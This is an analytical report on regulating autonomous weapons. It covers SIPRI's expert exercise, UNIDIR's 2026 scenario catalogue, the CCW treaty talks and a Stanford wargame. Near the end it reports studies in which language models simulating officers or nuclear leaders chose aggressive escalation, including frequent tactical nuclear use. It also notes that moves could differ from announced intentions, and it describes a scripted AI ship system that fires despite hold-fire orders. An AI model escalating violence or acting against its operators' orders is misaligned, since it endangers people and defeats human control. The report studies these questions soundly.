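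Participants disagreed about how tightly to restrict attacks on *pick-up trucks*. All of them wanted much stricter control measures than for tanks, and more than half wanted a categorical ban on designing or using autonomous weapons to attack objects that are military only by use, location or purpose. They feared that a truck's status might change after launch. Some also doubted that software could reliably tell a gun turret from a civilian object of similar shape, such as a small crane.

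The others rejected an unconditional ban. They argued that whether such an attack was permissible depended on where the truck was, how much military advantage its destruction would bring, and what the attacker would otherwise use. They would have set strict limits on the area, duration and scale of the attack, and some would have excluded places where civilians might be present. If the alternative is a large bomb on the highway, a small munition that searches for turrets may well be safer for civilians. But this argument depends on knowing the alternative, and the scenario didn't specify one.

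Participants split equally over *Soldiers in trenches*. The legal dispute concerned soldiers who are *hors de combat* (out of the fight because they are wounded or surrendering), whom the law forbids attacking. Opponents of Beta-100 thought the risk of hitting such soldiers was too high, and that software could not recognise signs that depend so heavily on context. Supporters replied that the law places the duty to spare these soldiers on the user, not the weapon. They thought the law allows some delay between the user's judgement and the explosion if the user keeps the flight short and the area small.

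The supporters are right about who bears the duty, but that doesn't make the duty easier to carry out. Suppose State A sends several munitions into one trench. The first explosion wounds a soldier, who falls beside his rifle. He is still in uniform and visibly armed, so he matches Beta-100's target profile, and the weapon in the scenario has no way to recognise that he is wounded. The user can foresee this at launch, but artillery fired into the same trench would not spare him either. Some participants judged autonomous weapons against such alternatives, while others thought the law requires human judgement throughout the attack, however good the technology becomes.

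Several participants would have refused to use Beta-100 even if the law allowed it. Some said that reducing a person to data points violates human dignity. Others worried that such weapons would spread, escalate conflicts or reach malicious users.

The only unanimous rejection concerned *civilians taking part in hostilities*. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they participate directly in the fighting, but lawyers dispute what counts as participation, and even a person on the spot can find it hard to judge. Beta's second variation inferred an intention to use force from a person's weapon, "offensive posture" and apparent emotions.

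The participants' unanimous objection went beyond emotion recognition, a method almost anyone would reject. Almost all held that nobody should design or use an autonomous weapon against these civilians, whatever its targeting criteria. A few said they might reconsider if the weapon responded to actions, such as firing a gun, in a predictable environment and with better technology.

Bruun gives no separate verdict on the facial-recognition version, which State A would have used in cities. She does report a wider dispute about using autonomous weapons where civilians may be present. Some participants would have banned them there, because civilians move around and a user can't estimate the harm in advance. Others would have relied on tighter limits, or accepted more risk for an especially valuable target, as the proportionality rule permits. Both sides wanted users to be reasonably sure that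 the surroundings would not change significantly after launch.

### Machine learning and predictability

Many participants considered 85 per cent accuracy too low in any context. Others thought that strict limits on targets and surroundings could compensate for it. Both groups accepted that a weapon with 50 per cent accuracy or less would probably be indiscriminate in all circumstances.

About half of the participants considered the machine-learning version of Alpha off-limits, even though it was right 95 per cent of the time, ten percentage points more than the version with fixed rules. They argued that users can't understand how such software reaches its results, and so can't sufficiently anticipate or control what the weapon will do. The other half would have compensated for this by limiting the weapon to a smaller area and a shorter flight.

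I would be easy to read this as a straight vote on machine learning, but the designers had changed several things at once.

The new version also recognised some civilian objects and shut itself down if it found one within 20 metres of the target. Its intended setting had changed too, from an empty combat zone to one where civilians might be present. The scenario alone can't separate the effects of these changes, but the reasons participants gave help to do so, because they were about the software itself.

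Participants agreed much more about *online learning*, in which a weapon keeps changing how it recognises targets after launch. They considered this off-limits because users could not anticipate how a weapon would behave if its criteria might change without their knowledge.

Machine learning also raised the question of who answers for a mistake. About half of the participants thought investigators could not trace a violation of the law unless they could explain the software's internal workings. The rest thought it was enough to record who programmed, tested and launched the weapon, and to give each of them clear responsibilities.

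### From the answers to "human agency"

Bruun notices that many participants did not object to any single feature so much as to a combination. She groups the sources of unpredictability under three headings: the target, the environment and the weapon's own software. Once a scenario contained more than one of them, most participants found it problematic or impermissible. Sorting the six versions under her headings gives roughly this picture:

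| Version | Unpredictable features | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha-100, tanks | None | Most accepted it |
| Alpha variation 1, tanks | Environment, software | Divided over both features |
| Alpha variation 2, pick-up trucks | Target, environment, software | All wanted much stricter measures; more than half wanted a categorical limit |
| Beta-100, soldiers | Target, software | Split equally |
| Beta variation 1, officers | Target, environment, software | No separate verdict |
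| Beta variation 2, civilians who fight | Target, software | All rejected it |

The table fits Bruun's idea only loosely. Responses to versions with two unpredictable features ranged from an even split to unanimous rejection, so the number of features can't be all that matters. No version has exactly one unpredictable feature, so the exercise offers little evidence that the line falls between one and two. The participants who rejected machine learning outright objected to even one such feature.

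Bruun concludes that nearly all the assessments rested on preserving *human agency*, which she defines as the ability to "reasonably anticipate and control the behaviour and effects" of the weapon. The objections describe cases where the user lacks this ability. A user who sends a weapon after pick-up trucks may not know whether the trucks will still be in military use when it strikes. Near a village, the user may not know who will be standing beside the target. If the weapon uses machine learning, the user may not know what the software will identify as a tank.

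She proposes basing regulation on this idea. Rules would forbid designs and uses that always undermine agency, and set conditions for the rest. Participants found the conditions easier to agree on than the bans. They wanted users to know how the weapon performs and fails in different surroundings, and to have reliable, up-to-date information about civilian movements inside and beyond the target area. They also wanted clear responsibilities for everyone involved, including programmers and the people who label training data.

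### Whether two weapons and a panel of lawyers can support it

The idea of "human agency" predates the exercise. PAX's *Increasing Complexity* (2023) describes a joint statement, supported by 55 states, that stressed the importance of retaining it. Boulanin and colleagues had also used the term. They wanted users to have reasonable certainty about a weapon's effects and, as a separate requirement, to exercise "judgement and intent", which they equated with agency. Bruun's definition includes foresight and control but doesn't mention judgement.

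Under Bruun's definition, the user of an anti-personnel weapon has agency if the weapon behaves exactly as he expects and he can stop it at any time, even if he launches it without considering whether the attack is right. The definition also doesn't capture the objection from dignity, although Bruun counts concern for those affected among the reasons for agency. Participants who thought it degrading for a machine to select people from sensor data would presumably still object if the machine did so predictably and under the user's full control.

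The choice of participants probably favoured Bruun's definition. SIPRI announced that the exercise had brought together 25 military lawyers and government policy advisers, along with experts from universities, civil society and the ICRC. Bruun thanks 22 experts by name and acknowledges that most participants specialised in international humanitarian law. That law already requires attackers to anticipate civilian harm and military advantage, so it is unsurprising that people trained in it agreed that anticipation matters. Engineers might have asked first whether the accuracy figures were believable, and philosophers might have spent longer on dignity, which Bruun says participants often invoked but rarely explained.

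The questions had a similar slant because SIPRI took them from its review of the government talks, especially those under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Blanchard and Goussac (2025) point out in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* that this choice of forum narrows the discussion to a subset of humanitarian-law rules. The panel was not entirely independent of the earlier work, since the 2024 participants included Goussac, who had co-written the 2020 report, and Michael Siegrist, who had attended the 2019 workshop. Preparation also takes time and staff, so governments with more of both could argue their case better.

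The choice of weapons limits the conclusion further. Both are loitering munitions in a land war between two states, meant mainly for use without a radio link. Neither resembles a naval gun that shoots down missiles, or software that gives an officer a list of targets to approve. Boulanin and colleagues' framework included approval systems, but SIPRI's participants never had to say how much thought an approval requires.

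The 2020 report does offer some support for the general idea from outside the exercise. Boulanin and colleagues reviewed existing weapons and found that armed forces already restrict where, when and against what these weapons can fire, partly to avoid attacks on their own troops. So it seems reasonable to treat the ability to anticipate and control a weapon as a minimum condition, even for weapons that SIPRI didn't test.

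Bruun's definition is much less useful for deciding hard cases. Both sides of the trench dispute could accept it and still disagree about whether 20 unsupervised minutes count as "reasonable" control. Eklund observes in *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that words such as "predictability" have no definitive meaning and that people must interpret them for each application. The scenarios avoided this problem by specifying the context, but people applying a general rule about agency must interpret it again in each new context. A negotiator would learn more from the conditions that participants set, such as shorter flights or better information about civilians, than from the principle that Bruun drew from them.

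## The UN scenario catalogue of 2026 and the treaty talks it serves

Participants in the Stockholm exercise could set conditions for a particular weapon in a particular place, but a treaty has to cover weapons and places that its drafters never discussed. Diplomats in the talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons therefore made the rule depend on the circumstances, calling in their December 2025 draft for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In mid-2026 UNIDIR published a catalogue of invented attacks to help governments work out what that phrase would require in practice.

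### A draft rule that depends on context

The draft follows what diplomats call the *two-tier approach*, which would ban autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully and regulate the rest. The UN Secretary-General called for a treaty on these lines in 2023. Many delegations support the idea, but it was never part of the mandate of the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), which conducts the talks. From 2024 to 2026, the group's task was to agree by consensus on elements of an "instrument" without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

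In the December version of its draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the first tier bans weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise incapable of lawful use. It also bans any use in which the weapon's effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. For the second tier, the draft lists measures through which states should ensure appropriate judgement and control:

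- A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a human assesses the legal obligations.
- Users limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks the weapon can make by itself.
- The weapon can't significantly change the parameters of its mission without human intervention, for example by learning during the flight.
- Users can deactivate the weapon in time, or it destroys or disables itself.
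- The weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

Most of these resemble the control measures from Stockholm. Only the legal assessment is explicitly a task for a human. The draft defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, so it could hardly reserve any of these tasks for a person without banning the whole category. People therefore exercise control mainly through the limits they set before launch and their ability to stop the weapon. The definition also excludes software that recommends targets to a person who then decides.

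Human Rights Watch (2026) objected in January that the draft did not make clear that a lack of human control warrants a prohibition. The worry is understandable, since the draft lists measures that states "should" take, and "context-appropriate" leaves each state to judge what is appropriate.

A new version on 5 June 2026 listed the "operational context" among the factors that determine the appropriate level of human judgement and control. States had already agreed in 2019 that the operational context and the weapon's characteristics should affect how people and machines interact. Listing the context as a factor doesn't determine which level suits which context.

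### What the catalogue contains

The catalogue grew out of consultations that UNIDIR held with governments and experts in different regions. Yasmin Afina reported on them in 2025 in *Regional Perspectives on the Application of International Humanitarian Law to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina summarise the results in *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis*. According to their summary, many disagreements about autonomous weapons come from older disagreements about the law itself, and governments were not ready to settle on one interpretation but were interested in practical measures for complying with the law. UNIDIR also concluded that scenario exercises were an effective way to find such measures. In doing so it endorsed its own method, and Afina later co-wrote the catalogue.

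If the disagreements are older than autonomous weapons, people running an exercise can easily mistake a general legal dispute for one about autonomy. Two lawyers who disagree about an autonomous strike on a truck might disagree just as much about a strike by a piloted aircraft. One of the catalogue's general questions helps to separate the two kinds of dispute. It is whether the autonomous weapon would be at least as reliable, in legal terms, as a non-autonomous one used for the same effect.

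UNIDIR consulted military, technical, legal and academic experts between September 2025 and January 2026, and announced the finished catalogue on 3 July in its *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* (2026). The catalogue covers two fictional wars. In the first, the neighbouring states of Alpha and Beta (unrelated to the Stockholm munitions) fight over a mountain border and a shared sea. Alpha has better technology, Beta has larger forces, and both have autonomous weapons. This war has ten scenarios on land, eleven at sea and eight in the air, including an attack near a hydroelectric dam with a command post inside, the interception of a merchant ship, and a submarine contact near an undersea cable. In the second war, Alpha fights an organised group, the Delta Armed Group, also on land, at sea and in the air. The catalogue covers a much wider range of situations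 than the four land scenarios of 2021.

Each scenario starts from a military problem, and an autonomous weapon is only one possible way to solve it. After a heading that classifies the scenario, the template has five parts:

- **Narrative:** what is happening, where, and what the forces know.
- **Mission and targets:** what the attacker wants to achieve and what it may attack.
- **Options for use:** several roles an autonomous weapon could play, each with likely targets and main risks. The list implies no ranking and no judgement that any option is lawful.
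- **Operational variables:** the catalogue's name for factors, such as the reliability of intelligence or the presence of civilians. Each has a favourable, an adverse and an uncertain variant.
- **Legal questions:** prompts about distinction, precautions, proportionality and other rules that matter in the scenario.

Most of the legal questions are about what the machine can do, such as whether it can detect medical staff and whether its developers trained it on the emblem used locally, which may be a red crescent rather than a red cross. An engineer could answer many of these with a test result. The questions about people are fewer and harder. In an urban combat scenario, one of them is whether the law requires a human to carry out the tasks that reduce civilian harm, and on what legal basis. Participants who work quickly through the long technical list could easily spend too little time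 on this question.

### A convoy at a canal bridge

Scenario Land-102 shows how the template works. Alpha wants to destroy a Beta supply convoy before it reaches the troops defending the city of Beta Prime. The convoy contains two armoured vehicles, two military cargo trucks and an unknown number of commercial vehicles. One of the commercial vehicles carries specialised munitions or air-defence parts, but Alpha doesn't know which vehicle. The light is poor and civilian vehicles share the road. The convoy is approaching a canal bridge, where Alpha can attack it before it disperses into a more populated area. Alpha's forces may attack only military objectives that they have positively identified.

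The scenario offers four options. An autonomous weapon could attack the escorts and the confirmed military trucks, attack the commercial vehicle with the special cargo, suppress the escorts while ground troops attack, or watch the bridge and fire if vehicles try to go around it.

The right-hand column below shows how a user might answer after choosing the first option and changing one variable at a time, leaving the other six favourable. These answers are only illustrations. The catalogue contains no legal conclusions, and another user could reasonably answer differently.

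| Variable | Variant | Situation | What a user might keep with a person, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Favourable | Several sensors track the convoy and identify the vehicle types | Approving the list of vehicles, because the weapon then only has to follow what people have identified |
| | Adverse | Tracking breaks off under cloud, and nobody is sure of the convoy's size | Identification, because a farm lorry may have joined during a gap |
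| | Uncertain | Sensors and informants disagree about the number of vehicles and the special cargo | Judging the military advantage, because a convoy without the cargo justifies less civilian harm |
| Civilians | Favourable | Little civilian traffic | The proportionality judgement, which a person can make before launch if the flight is short |
| | Adverse | Civilian vehicles within the convoy and near the bridge | Approving every shot, because one car can make an attack unlawful |
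| | Uncertain | Traffic comes and goes unpredictably | Cancelling the attack, because the estimate from before launch may be out of date |
| Telling vehicles apart | Favourable | Armoured escorts look clearly different from civilian vehicles | Identifying the cargo trucks, because this variant makes only the escorts easy to recognise |
| | Adverse | Military trucks look like commercial ones | Identifying every truck from more than its shape, such as where it set out |
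| | Uncertain | Signals suggest a military load but don't prove it | Deciding how much evidence is enough, because the law presumes civilian status in case of doubt |
| Terrain | Favourable | The bridge holds the convoy in one place | Weighing damage to the bridge, because civilians use it too |
| | Adverse | Canals and vegetation restrict the view from the ground | Approving the shot from live aerial video, because troops nearby can't check the identification |
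| | Uncertain | The convoy may turn off before the bridge | Deciding whether to attack elsewhere, because the estimate of civilian harm was for the bridge |
| Sensors | Favourable | Stable weather allows constant tracking | The final legal checks, because clear images don't settle whether the attack is proportionate |
| | Adverse | Cloud and poor light blur the picture | Deciding whether to attack at all, because an operator may see no more than the software does |
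| | Uncertain | The weather suddenly worsens during the attack | Deciding whether to continue, because the remaining vehicles may be harder to identify |
| Electronic interference | Favourable | No significant interference | Approving the shot, because a remote operator has reliable information |
| | Adverse | Interference creates duplicate or inconsistent tracks | Tracking, because someone must work out which tracks are real vehicles |
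| | Uncertain | Nobody knows the source or pattern of the interference | Launching, with an instruction to break off if contact fails, because the radio link may be next |
| Time window | Favourable | The convoy is on its own before it reaches a populated area | Approving the shot, because there is time for a second look |
| | Adverse | Delay may let the convoy disperse among more civilians | Deciding whether to let it go, because a rushed shot and a late one both endanger civilians |
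| | Uncertain | Nobody knows exactly when the convoy will reach the bridge | Activating the weapon, because one launched too early may meet other traffic first |

In these answers, a worse situation can change which task should stay with humans, not just how much human control is needed. When the intelligence changes, that task shifts from approving a list to identifying vehicles, and then to judging the convoy's value. In poor light, adding an operator may achieve very little, because the operator sees the same blurred picture. An exercise that recorded only "in the loop" or "on the loop" would miss these differences.

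The uncertain variant is useful because commanders often have to decide without knowing whether conditions are good or bad. But "uncertain" doesn't mean the same thing for every variable. In this variant, sensors and informants contradict each other, traffic is unpredictable, and the weather definitely gets worse. A designer who compared "uncertain" answers across variables would be mixing conflicting evidence, future risk and a certain change for the worse.

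Some variants also contradict the narrative, although they are supposed to leave its central facts unchanged. For example, in the favourable variant for intelligence, Alpha has positively identified the vehicle with the special cargo, which the narrative rules out. A facilitator who uses this variant has to change the narrative too.

The harder cases combine variants. Civilian cars driving among the trucks are a reason to have a human approve each shot, but there is little time to do so if the convoy is also about to disperse. The seven variables allow 2,187 combinations, although some make no sense, such as stable weather with cloud that interrupts the tracking.

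### Running the exercise

Persi Paoli and colleagues suggest eight steps, which organisers can fit into a short internal meeting or a workshop of several days:

1. Define the purpose, such as testing a policy or assessing a particular weapon.
2. Choose the type of war, the domain and the scenario.
3. Review the starting conditions and add the country's own rules.
4. Choose one option for using an autonomous weapon, with its targets and intended effect.
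5. Discuss how the law applies, what human judgement and control the situation needs, and what safeguards and technology would be necessary.
6. Change one or more variables, or the option, and reconsider the conclusions.
7. Compare the answers across options, domains, levels of difficulty or countries.
8. Record the findings and the points that need more work.

They recommend adding complications gradually, but they also let organisers change several variables at once, which makes it hard to tell what changed participants' minds, as in Stockholm.

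The facilitator must record every change and say clearly which facts come from the original scenario. Participants also add facts without noticing. A pilot might assume that the convoy will return tomorrow and conclude that Alpha can wait. The facilitator should ask the pilot to state that assumption, then check that it fits the story. The facilitator should also encourage members of quieter professions to speak, bring people back from general arguments about "killer robots" to the mission, and avoid steering them towards an answer.

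Staying neutral is hard because the facilitator also chooses the scenario and the variants. A facilitator who always picks clear weather and empty roads will tend to get answers more favourable to autonomy, even without arguing for it.

Users can start with a weapon and look for its lawful uses. For example, if a munition reliably recognises armoured vehicles but confuses military trucks with freight lorries, its users in Land-102 might limit it to the two escorts and give up on destroying the supplies. Users can also start with the intended use and derive the technical requirements. To attack the cargo trucks in poor light, a weapon might need better sensors, a radio link that survives jamming, and software that keeps it within a set distance of the bridge.

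Working backwards from the use is valuable before a government buys a weapon, while it can still change the specification. It works less well for judgements that don't reduce to a measurement. Engineers can specify how accurately a sensor must count the cars near the bridge, but not how many cars are too many, because that depends on how much destroying the convoy matters that night. If the group lists "must assess proportionality" as a requirement, it has given the judgement to a machine without discussing whether a machine should make it.

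### Comparing answers when users can change the questions

The scenarios deliberately leave out forces, weapon specifications, doctrine and rules of engagement, which also means nobody has to put secrets into a shared document. Users may change everything else, including the mission and the number of civilians. The catalogue is also meant to let governments compare how they apply the law. Persi Paoli and colleagues argue that this is still possible when users change a scenario, provided they mark their changes clearly.

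Marking the changes is necessary but not enough. One government might test the convoy attack with a munition that flies for 20 minutes and let the software identify trucks, while another tests it with a munition that flies for six hours and insists that a person identify them. The records would show that both the weapons and the answers differed, but not whether the second government would have accepted the 20-minute munition. To find out, both governments would have to judge the same weapon.

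Secrecy makes this worse, because governments are least likely to reveal the facts that best explain their answers, such as how often their software mistakes a lorry for a military truck. Facilitators are also supposed to record views without attributing them unless participants have agreed otherwise. This may encourage officials to speak frankly, but readers can't compare Brazil's answer with Russia's if the notes don't name either country. At international meetings, governments are encouraged to say whether a view is their national position, a hypothetical analysis or a first thought, which would prevent some misunderstandings, at least when they agree to be named.

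The catalogue doesn't require a common answer sheet either. Persi Paoli and colleagues suggest discussing whether a person should be in, on or out of the loop for identification, selection and engagement, but note that no formal classification exists. The Stockholm exercise used only two basic weapons, but everyone assessed the same ones and filled in the same sheets.

Governments could combine the two approaches. Each could first judge the unchanged convoy scenario with the same invented weapon, then repeat the exercise privately with its own weapons and rules. The first round would let governments compare their judgements, and the second would help each government's planners. The current catalogue seems better suited to helping planners, which is still worthwhile because many states have no national position on autonomous weapons and too few specialists to write scenarios from scratch.

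### What the talks decided in 2026

The rule that the scenarios were meant to clarify kept changing. According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a July draft still required human judgement and control but no longer restricted targets to those that are military by nature. The December version had expressed that restriction with the vaguer phrase "military objects", which the ICRC apparently reads the same way. In the convoy scenario, the ICRC's version would let an autonomous weapon attack the armoured vehicles but not the commercial vehicle carrying the munitions, because that vehicle is military only through its current use. The ICRC wanted the restriction back, along with a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

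The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years. By then "human judgement and control" had become "control and human judgment", which on its own could suggest that a machine may do the controlling. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, a Greek delegate preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. In another, from the last day of the talks, Türkiye's delegate said that the phrase created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use.

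On the same day the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, explained that a weapon falls outside the definition only if people choose its target themselves, which can mean choosing a "specific group of targets" such as a particular formation. A weapon that picks its own targets from a category is covered. By this reasoning, a munition that searches the road for military trucks would count as a lethal autonomous weapon system, whereas one that a commander sends against this particular convoy might not. But the convoy keeps merging with civilian traffic, so the weapon might still have to work out which vehicles belong to the convoy. A catalogue scenario could show negotiators where their definition, as well as their rule, is unclear.

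Governments still disagreed about the agreement's purpose. At a preparatory meeting the following week, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced through last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had disappeared. It wanted to negotiate a binding protocol. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted to leave the "forms and methods" of human control to individual states.

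The treaty's review conference ran in Geneva from 16 November until early on 21 November. It gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, as News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports, but it did not authorise negotiations on a binding treaty. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. About 100 countries had supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. Decisions need consensus, so any one of the treaty's 128 parties could have blocked a stronger mandate.

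Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are fair. The group had spent three years on elements for an instrument without a decision on its legal status, and it will now spend two more developing an instrument with that status still undecided. But the conference's Swiss president said this work would clarify which weapons the law can prohibit and which it can only regulate, the question behind the two-tier approach. Scenarios could help answer it by showing whether governments that accept the same wording would also agree on which attacks are acceptable.

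There is little public sign so far that any government has used the catalogue in this way. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists four 90-minute workshops that UNIDIR planned for delegates between 31 August and 3 September, each scheduled before the day's formal talks. Its page for the 2026 sessions includes no results from these workshops and no document presented as a state's findings from the scenarios. The catalogue had been out for less than five months when the review conference ended. Governments may also have used it privately, since a realistic national exercise would probably involve classified details about their weapons.

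## A crisis wargame in which players choose who fires

The experts who scored UNIDIR's scenarios or filled in SIPRI's answer sheets judged someone else's attack. In a wargame designed at Stanford University, national-security experts instead had to agree on orders for warships in the middle of a crisis, and one of the orders let an AI system choose targets and fire on its own. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, first posted March 2024) reports the results. The researchers also had large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, play the same game to see whether simulated players behave like human ones.

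### The crisis and the seven orders

The game takes place in a fictional 2026. The United States has promised Taiwan new missiles, China has responded with large exercises, and an American aircraft carrier and its escorts have sailed towards the Taiwan Strait. Chinese maritime militia boats are manoeuvring dangerously close to the American ships, and militia members have shot at a US helicopter and missed. The American crews are overworked, and their manned defences can't respond quickly enough.

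The ships carry a new AI system that nobody has used in a crisis. It links the defences of the whole group, tells friend from foe and decides which threats to deal with first. It can fire by itself or leave the final decision to a person. According to the briefing, it is 25 to 30 per cent more effective in combat when it fires by itself. The group's commander wants permission to switch it on.

Each team advises the president. The six roles are the deputy national security adviser, who chairs the meeting, the deputy secretaries of defence and state, the vice chairman of the joint chiefs of staff, the deputy director of national intelligence, and the commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific. The president has set three priorities, in this order: protect American service members, limit damage to the ships, and avoid escalating the crisis with China.

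The team then picks from seven orders. Three of them determine who decides:

- **Automatic fire:** the AI picks the target and decides to fire. The order doesn't say whether anyone supervises, so this could be "on the loop" or "off the loop".
- **Manual firing control:** the AI picks the target and a person decides whether to fire, which puts the human in the loop.
- **Human decision:** a person does both, which is full direct control of these two tasks.

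The other four orders determine when the ships may fire: if any Chinese vessel comes close, only if fired upon, only with the president's approval, or not at all. Teams could tick as many orders as they liked, so a team might combine "hold fire unless fired upon" with manual firing control.

### Accuracy and training made no clear difference

The latest version of the study covers 214 players in 48 teams, up from 107 players in 21 teams in an earlier version. The players came from universities, the armed forces, intelligence agencies and government.

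Lamparth and colleagues randomly varied two facts between teams. Some teams read that the system had assessed threats correctly 70 to 85 per cent of the time in tests, and others read 95 to 99 per cent. Some had a crew trained mostly on computers, and others had one trained thoroughly in conditions much like the crisis.

Neither fact had a statistically clear effect on the human teams' orders. In the earlier, smaller sample, Lamparth and colleagues saw signs that accuracy mattered, but this could have been chance.

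This is surprising, because the difference in accuracy is large. If the system assessed 300 boats and aircraft, it would get 45 to 90 wrong at the lower accuracy and 3 to 15 at the higher one. The players may have thought that even three mistakes were too many when each could start a war with China, or they may have had firm views on who should fire that no test result would change. There may also have been too few teams to detect anything but a very large effect. If 24 teams saw each accuracy figure and about half of all teams chose a particular order, the two groups would have to differ by roughly 28 percentage points before the difference stood out from chance.

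The paper also omits the figure that would matter most to a negotiator, the share of human teams that chose each firing order. It gives only the differences between the human teams and the language models, so a reader can't tell from it whether automatic fire was popular or rare among the experts. But Lamparth and colleagues have posted their data for others to analyse.

Keating (2026), a journalist at Vox, joined a later run of the game in Washington in autumn 2025 and described it in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*. The players, mostly political staffers and China specialists, took the Chinese side and had a similar AI system with 95 per cent accuracy. Every group kept a human in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became. Keating doesn't give the number of groups, and these players may have been more cautious than serving officers, so the result is weak evidence about what a navy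 would do.

### What the game adds to a panel's opinion

An expert on UNIDIR's panel could choose "in the loop" without giving anything up. In the Stanford game, players who make the same choice give up a system that is supposed to fight better on its own, while American sailors are in danger and their commander is asking for help. The players also have to persuade each other, since each team submits a single answer. A game can therefore show whether people keep to a principle when it conflicts with their assigned objective.

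Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that much of a wargame's value comes from showing how and why players reach a decision. A team may discount a piece of intelligence, or talk itself into something that no member would have proposed alone. The discussion after the game lets players explain their reasoning, which surveys rarely capture as well.

Consequences are supposed to be another advantage of wargames. In an interview with the Hoover Institution, Jacquelyn Schneider, one of this game's designers, lists them among the features that define a wargame, along with human players, rules and an immersive scenario. But in this game the main consequence doesn't depend on what the players decide. Three days after the first move, an American destroyer linked to the AI system opens fire on militia boats and kills many of the people on board, even if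 the team ordered the ships to hold fire at all costs.

The teams then plan a response to one of two versions of China. In one, China claims control of the seas and airspace around Taiwan. In the other, it condemns the attack but calls for calm, and its boats withdraw. This difference affected what the human teams chose.

The designers have a good reason to use a fixed script, because they can compare teams' responses when every team faces the same second move. But it means players never see the results of their own choice about who fires. They don't find out whether the operator they insisted on would have stopped the shot, or whether the automatic system they chose would have saved a ship. In this respect the game is closer to a two-part scenario exercise than to a wargame.

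### What the list of orders hides

The seven orders don't distinguish between kinds of target near the ships. A naval officer might reasonably want automatic fire against incoming missiles and a human decision about small boats. The officer could tick both automatic and manual fire, but the answer sheet would not record which order applied to which target. None of the orders lets the AI fire while a person watches and can veto the shot.

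The setting leaves out much of the law too. None of the six roles is a legal adviser, and the president's priorities don't mention civilians. A team can complete its answer sheet without discussing whether the people on the militia boats are lawful targets.

Another problem is that the scoring can't show how much control a team wanted humans to keep. To measure aggressiveness, Lamparth and colleagues count a team's aggressive choices and subtract its de-escalatory ones. They classify all three orders about who decides as aggressive, so a team that has a person choose the target and decide whether to fire gets the same mark for that order as a team that leaves both decisions to the AI. They admit that the classification is subjective and use it only to compare groups of players. It may be adequate for studying escalation.

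### Language models play the same game

For the simulated games, a single model received the briefing and descriptions of six players, wrote a conversation between them, and then gave the team's decision. Lamparth and colleagues ran ten such teams through all eight combinations of accuracy, training and Chinese response, making 80 games for each study. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and later added GPT-4o. The results apply only to these OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024.

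Over the whole game, the models' choices overlapped considerably with the humans'. In the version with 107 players, GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did, and GPT-4 did so for 8 of them. But who fires was one of the choices on which they differed. GPT-3.5 preferred automatic fire more than the humans did, while GPT-4 leaned towards letting the AI pick the target and a person fire. GPT-3.5 chose automatic fire in about 19 more of every 100 games than GPT-4 did. A researcher using simulated officers to study firing authority would therefore have got different answers from two models made by the same company.

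The models also responded to details that should matter less. They chose fewer aggressive actions when they decided without first writing a conversation between the players. With a longer conversation, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came closer to the humans' level of aggressiveness, while GPT-4o exceeded it. All three also selected more actions than human teams did. Lamparth and colleagues describe the conversations as having a "farcical harmony". Each simulated player made one short statement, mostly agreed with the others, and rarely answered anyone's argument, even when the instructions told the players to disagree.

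The most damaging result for the idea of simulated officers was that their described personalities had no statistically significant effect on what the teams chose, even when the researchers compared teams of strict pacifists with teams of aggressive sociopaths. Professional background, age and gender made no significant difference either.

UNIDIR's exercises revealed disagreements between professions. If a model gives much the same answer for a pacifist and a sociopath, there is little reason to expect it to reproduce disagreements between a lawyer and a pilot.

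Results from other games make it hard to summarise how models compare with people. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a game at George Mason University in December 2023, which the organisers adapted from a Stanford design, in which the humans were more aggressive than the AI. A single game proves little, but it is a reason not to assume that the software is always more aggressive.

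### Nuclear crises between newer models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested more recent models in longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games totalling 329 turns. There were no human players.

In each turn, both models first assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Neither could see the other's choice before making its own. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to imitate an accident, and told only that model about it.

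Claude used tactical nuclear weapons (those meant for the battlefield) or escalated further in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a lesser choice. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but they never chose any of the eight options that involved concessions, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender.

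Time pressure seemed to affect GPT-5.2 strongly. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne points out that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so he can't fully separate the two effects.

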